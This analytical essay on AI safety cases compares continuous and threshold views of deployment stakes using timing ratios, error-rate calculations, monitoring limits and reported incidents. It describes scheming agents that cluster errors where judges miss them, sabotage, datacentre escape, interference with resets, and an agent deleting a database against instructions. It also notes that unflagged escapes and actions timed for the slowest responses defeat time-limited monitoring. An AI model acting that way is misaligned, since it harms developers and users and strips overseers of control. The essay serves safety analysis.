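Much of this dispute is about timing. A commenter on Barak's review agrees that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be too fast for people to catch one AI system taking over its developer's datacentre before another succeeds for good. Suppose people need four months to learn from a serious failure and change their methods. They have time for three rounds of learning if the first serious failure comes a year before failures become fatal, but none if it comes two months before. The number of rounds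 is again a ratio of two times, but nobody has measured either.

An unknown deadline therefore doesn't refute the continuous view, because the deadline exists whether or not anyone knows it. But not knowing it limits how people can use the timing ratio. If a developer knows only that a harm will become irreversible between one and ten years from now, with every date equally likely, a two-year response has an 11% chance of coming too late. If the developer can't give even an earliest date, they can't calculate the ratio, and it is safer to treat the next step as irreversible.

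## Should safety arguments treat stakes as a continuum?

A developer who can't calculate a timing ratio still has to decide whether to deploy a system, and a safety case has to support that decision. In the debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the first three of the four claims give the research agent's error rate, ε. The fourth claim is that the deployment can tolerate errors at that rate, which turns a continuous scale into a yes-or-no decision by setting a threshold.

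### How sharp is the line in the debate safety case?

The fourth claim holds if the agent is very unlikely to make Z errors, the number needed for an unacceptable outcome, before the next reset. Buhl and colleagues give no figures. Suppose the agent takes n = 10,000 actions in each 12-hour run and ε is 0.001, so that it makes about 10 errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least Z errors is

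P(X ≥ Z) = Σ C(n, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up over i from Z to n,

where X is the number of errors and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of n. The table gives this chance for three values of Z and for longer runs at the same speed.

| Time between resets | Expected errors | At least 12 errors | At least 20 errors | At least 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10 | 30% | 0.3% | 2.5 in 10 million |
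| 24 hours | 20 | 98% | 53% | 2% |
| 48 hours | 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 96% |

If sabotage needs 30 bad actions, a developer who resets the datacentre twice a day has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of at least one successful sabotage in a year. With one reset a day, the developer should expect about eight successful sabotages a year. Doubling the interval between resets moves the deployment from clearly low-stakes to clearly high-stakes, although the agent and its error rate are the same.

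Z can also change. Buhl and colleagues point out that retraining during use may make the agent more capable and able to do the same damage in fewer steps, which would lower Z. If Z fell from 30 to 20, the chance of sabotage in a 12-hour run would rise about 14,000-fold. Uncertainty about Z also raises the estimated risk. A developer who is 90% sure that Z is 30, but thinks it might be 12, faces a 3% risk per run, nearly all of it from the possibility that Z is 12.

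Buhl and colleagues list what should count as an action inside the datacentre as an open question. Sabotage may take dozens of actions if each is one line of code, but only one if an action is a whole experiment. They also name three ways the agent could do harm (false research, malicious code hidden in its output, and escape from the datacentre) but work out only the first. Each has its own Z, and if the agent could escape with a single bad action, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 actions would be above 99.99%.

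### Why errors may not be independent

Errors in research tend to come in groups, because an agent that misunderstands a method will misapply it every time. Errors that survive training may also share a cause, since they are the ones the judges failed to recognise. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a scheming agent that makes errors only where the judges can't catch them, as parts of a single plan.

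Suppose the error rate is 0.0005 in 99 runs out of 100 and about 0.05 in the remaining one. The average is still 0.001, but the bad run produces around 500 errors. The chance that a randomly chosen run reaches 30 errors is therefore about 1%, or 40,000 times the chance if errors were independent.

If the developer knows only the average, the most that anyone can guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability:

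P(X ≥ Z) ≤ nε/Z.

With 10 expected errors and Z = 30, the chance could be as high as 33%. An agent would reach this limit if it made exactly 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. To guarantee a chance below 1 in 10,000 without assuming anything about how errors cluster, the developer would have to reduce ε from one in a thousand to three in 10 million.

| What the developer can show | Chance of at least 30 errors in a run |
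|---|---|
| No run ever has more than 10 errors | None |
| Runs have 10 errors on average, and errors are independent | 2.5 in 10 million |
| Runs have 10 errors on average | Up to 33% |

For simplicity, Buhl and colleagues treat each claim in their case as either true or false, which is closest to the first row. They say a real case should use probabilities.

Repeated checks have the same weakness. In the proposed set-up, developers accept the agent's finished paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, all five debates in a set of five would miss it in one of every 100,000 flawed papers, but if no judge can recognise the flaw, all five will miss it every time.

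Errors could also add up across runs. Three runs working towards the same sabotage would make about 30 errors between them, giving the sabotage an even chance of success. The resets should prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with them. Copies of the same system might also arrive at the same plan without communicating, because they reason alike.

### The continuous version

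In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest replacing the count of bad actions with a measure of loss. The total shortfall against an aligned system would then be at most

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's bound from earlier. In the second, ε′ is the error rate remaining at the end of training, before any drift during use. Over T decisions, the system makes about ε′T such errors, and each causes a loss of at most ρ.

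Faster retraining lowers k, which appears only in the first term. It can't lower the second, because retraining relies on the same kind of judges as the original training. The table shows both terms for ε′ = 0.001, as multiples of ρ, ignoring constants.

| Decisions (T) | First term, retraining every 10 decisions | First term, retraining after every decision | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
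| 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 million |

For a developer who retrains every 10 decisions, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions. Beyond that point, better judges would reduce the bound more than faster retraining could.

How much the second term matters depends on what is at stake. If each decision earns money, the errors cost at most a constant share of the earnings, which a company may be able to afford. If the system guards something of fixed value and the worst decision destroys 1/100,000 of it, the second term reaches the full value after 100 million decisions. One copy making 1,000 decisions an hour would take 11 years to make that many, and 100 copies would take six weeks.

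The continuous version is less useful for sabotage that takes many steps, because ρ assigns the whole loss to the last step. A developer worried about both kinds of harm would need both calculations.

### Timing in a safety case for a coding agent

The main time period in the debate case is the interval between resets, but a case for an agent whose work ends up in a product involves several deadlines. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through a case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp has to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

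The paper considers three objections about timing, including the one discussed earlier about code that reaches a product before RobotCorp takes the agent down. Another is that the agent may become more capable within the three months, so the claim covers only a stated model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but can't add it to the product until the agent passes its tests again.

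The hardest objection concerns robots that customers already own. RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of its products, and suspending the agent does nothing about code it wrote last year. The paper proposes physical limits that no code can override, an audit of every released version that contains the agent's work, and a recall if the audit fails. It records anything these measures miss as a remaining risk.

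None of these answers is based on measured times yet. The plan is to set off a real alarm and record how long it takes to suspend the agent, whether the company finds all of the agent's code, and how often false alarms occur. RobotCorp would also plant attacks split across two to five pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) and count how many more requests go by before anyone notices. This measures detection latency in decisions instead of hours, like Christiano's k. The paper lists as a high-severity open problem that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond. This objection targets an inherited argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, which, according to the paper, will probably be dropped.

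Suppose RobotCorp notices harmful code 10 days after it enters the codebase and needs two more days to remove it. If the company releases software every 14 days, only the harmful code that entered in the first two days of a cycle, about 14% of the total, will be removed before the release. If the company instead held all code for 14 days before releasing it, reviewers working at the same speed would always have enough time to remove the harmful code, with a timing ratio of 12/14, or 0.86.

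### How current frameworks treat speed and reversibility

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses speed and reversibility to decide which dangers the company tracks most closely. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that the harm is either felt at once or beyond any feasible remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

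The criterion is binary and does not account for how long people take to notice a harm. A harm that builds up for a year and takes six months to reverse might not meet the criterion, because a feasible remedy exists. If nobody recognised the harm for two years, the remedy could come too late.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, makes a similar criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find no other technical reason why the framework leaves out persuasion, and he thinks people might be unable to stop or undo large-scale persuasion by AI once it started. But he accepts the purpose of the criterion. If people can deal with a harm after it begins, a company has good reason to leave it out of a framework for severe risks.

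Elsewhere, the same framework does compare two times. At its highest threshold for AI self-improvement, which is fully automated AI research, the concern is that new risks could appear faster than OpenAI's oversight can identify them. One sign of reaching this threshold would be a model producing an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, with that pace lasting several months. A thorough safety review that took six weeks would fill 30% of a 20-week cycle but 150% of a four-week one. These criteria may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

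Official definitions of losing control over AI also disagree about reversibility. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent that wipes a production database against instructions could meet the first definition but not the second, because its users can easily regain control.

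Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale with one axis for severity and another for persistence. They divide it into three levels. "Deviation" is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They say none of the boundaries are exact.

Persistence here means how hard it is to interrupt a harm. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes from falling, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore covers part of the correction time but leaves out restoration. They also had to estimate both axes from each scenario's economic cost alone, because few scenarios contained enough detail. Of the 40 they found in the literature, only 12 were concrete enough to plot. A crash that destroys $30 billion in a minute would get the same persistence score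 as a fault that costs $3 billion a year for a decade, so the scale, though continuous, can't separate fast harms from slow ones in its present form.

In their practical advice, Stix and colleagues draw a sharper distinction. They recommend deciding whether a deployment is high-stakes or not, and they list AI research and development among the high-stakes examples. Buhl and colleagues argue that their research agent is in a low-stakes setting. The two positions are compatible only because of the closed datacentre, the 12-hour limit and the reset, which a label such as "AI research" leaves out.

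### Limits in minutes

OpenAI has since adopted limits on its response time. It wants an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is also moving towards checking its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. OpenAI says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

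If the company met all of these limits, the slowest response would take about 91 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach. With a 30-hour deadline, a 91-minute response has a timing ratio of about 0.05. With the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database, the ratio is about 600. A limit in minutes therefore needs a stated deadline beside it, because a response that is easily fast enough for one harm can be far too slow to prevent another.

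The replay is also an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI knew what had happened and the recorded agents could not react to the new monitors. A real case in September gives better evidence. Business Today reports that monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

These limits are not yet a full safety case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in guidelines published in September 2026, and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment. OpenAI recommends an alert that calls a staff member and automatically pauses the training run before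 it does harm.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. During research, protection relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, but the model's alignment matters more as its access grows. The safeguards therefore change gradually, while the company still makes a firm decision at each stage.

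### Arguments for a scale

The best reason to treat stakes as a continuum is that developers then have to state their response times and support them with evidence. A developer who only has to call a deployment low-stakes can leave them out. Two deployments with timing ratios of 0.05 and 0.9 might both deserve that label today. If staff shortages made responses take 20% longer, the ratios would rise to 0.06 and 1.08.

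A scale also captures improvements that don't move a setting from high-stakes to low-stakes. Suppose a harm becomes irreversible at a constant rate, after 15 hours on average, and a company cuts its response time from 40 hours to 20. The ratio of response time to the average time before the harm becomes irreversible falls from 2.7 to 1.3, so the setting would still count as high-stakes. But the chance of a timely correction rises from 7% to 26%. If only the label mattered, the company would have little reason to make the change.

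### Arguments for a line

The strongest argument for a dividing line between low and high stakes is that calculating risk on a continuum requires numbers nobody can measure well. In the example with 30 bad actions, doubling the error rate raises the chance of sabotage almost 90,000-fold. To measure an error rate of one in a thousand to within 10%, with 95% confidence, a developer would need to find nearly 400 errors, which means checking almost 400,000 actions. The people checking would also have to recognise every error, and developers turn to debate because people can't always do that.

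Precise figures can also give a false impression of knowledge. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists the 1 in 10,000 target in the RobotCorp case as an open problem, because nobody has derived it or assessed how much confidence it deserves. A company under pressure to release a product might use such a figure without disclosing this.

Drawing a line between low and high stakes makes the result easier to check, although deciding which side a deployment is on still depends on unknown numbers. An auditor can read in a log whether staff paused an activity 30 minutes after an alert, but can't look up an expected loss of 0.3%. A formula also requires more estimates that could be too optimistic. If a timing ratio depends on the product of five estimates and each is 20% too favourable, a true ratio of 1 will appear as 0.4.

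Developers can get around thresholds too, especially vague ones. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would satisfy the company's standards for safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Even an exact time limit depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's first 30 minutes begin when a concern surfaces, so an escape that no monitor flags would never exceed the limit.

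Firm limits are most useful against gradual slippage. Suppose the developer in the debate example lengthens each run by 10% a month, because every extension lets the agent finish slightly more work. After eight months, runs have grown from 12 hours to almost 26, and the chance of 30 errors has risen from 2.5 in 10 million to more than 2%. No single extension looks dangerous, but a fixed limit of 14 hours would have stopped the second one.

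### A threshold on the timing ratio

A developer can measure stakes on a continuous scale and still use a threshold to make decisions. For each harm that matters, the developer would divide the slowest response time by the shortest time until the harm becomes irreversible. That ratio would have to stay below a fixed value, such as the one half that process engineers often use.

The debate example shows how much protection such a margin gives. The reset acts as a correction every 12 hours, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. At 10 errors per run, 30 errors take 36 hours to accumulate, so the ratio is 12/36, or 0.33. This equals nε/Z, the bound from Markov's inequality, so the timing ratio is also the highest possible chance of an unacceptable outcome when nothing is known about how errors cluster.

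If errors are independent, the chance is lower by an amount that depends on Z. All three deployments in the following table have a ratio of 0.5.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Expected errors per run | Chance of reaching Z if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 30 | About 1 in a million |

A margin of one half is generous for a diffuse failure but far too small for a concentrated one. When two bad actions are enough, reducing the chance to 0.3% would require a ratio of about 0.04. Using one margin for every harm in a safety case would therefore be a mistake, as is using one label for every deployment.

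Estimates of the slowest response time also need evidence, and unannounced drills can provide some. If 59 drills in a row finish within 24 hours, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar responses would too. Having the same confidence about 99% of responses requires 299 successful drills in a row, and 99.9% requires almost 3,000. Few developers will run that many, so most need automatic limits, such as a pause that takes effect unless someone cancels it. Drills are even weaker evidence about an AI system that chooses when to act, because it would act when the response would be among the slowest 1%.

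Suppose a company gives an agent permission to delete customer data, and customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion. The company's slowest drill took 20 hours, for a ratio of 0.42. When the company adds more agents, the queue of alerts grows and the slowest response rises to 30 hours, for a ratio of 0.63. Under the rule, the company then has to hire reviewers, extend the undo period to more than 60 hours or withdraw the permission. An auditor can check all this using only the company's settings and drill records.

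The threshold can't cover harms with no delay or an unknown deadline. Buhl and colleagues suggest extending their method to such cases by running the debate on several possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They think this might repair their third claim but only part of the fourth, since a single error that survives the debate could still cause the harm.
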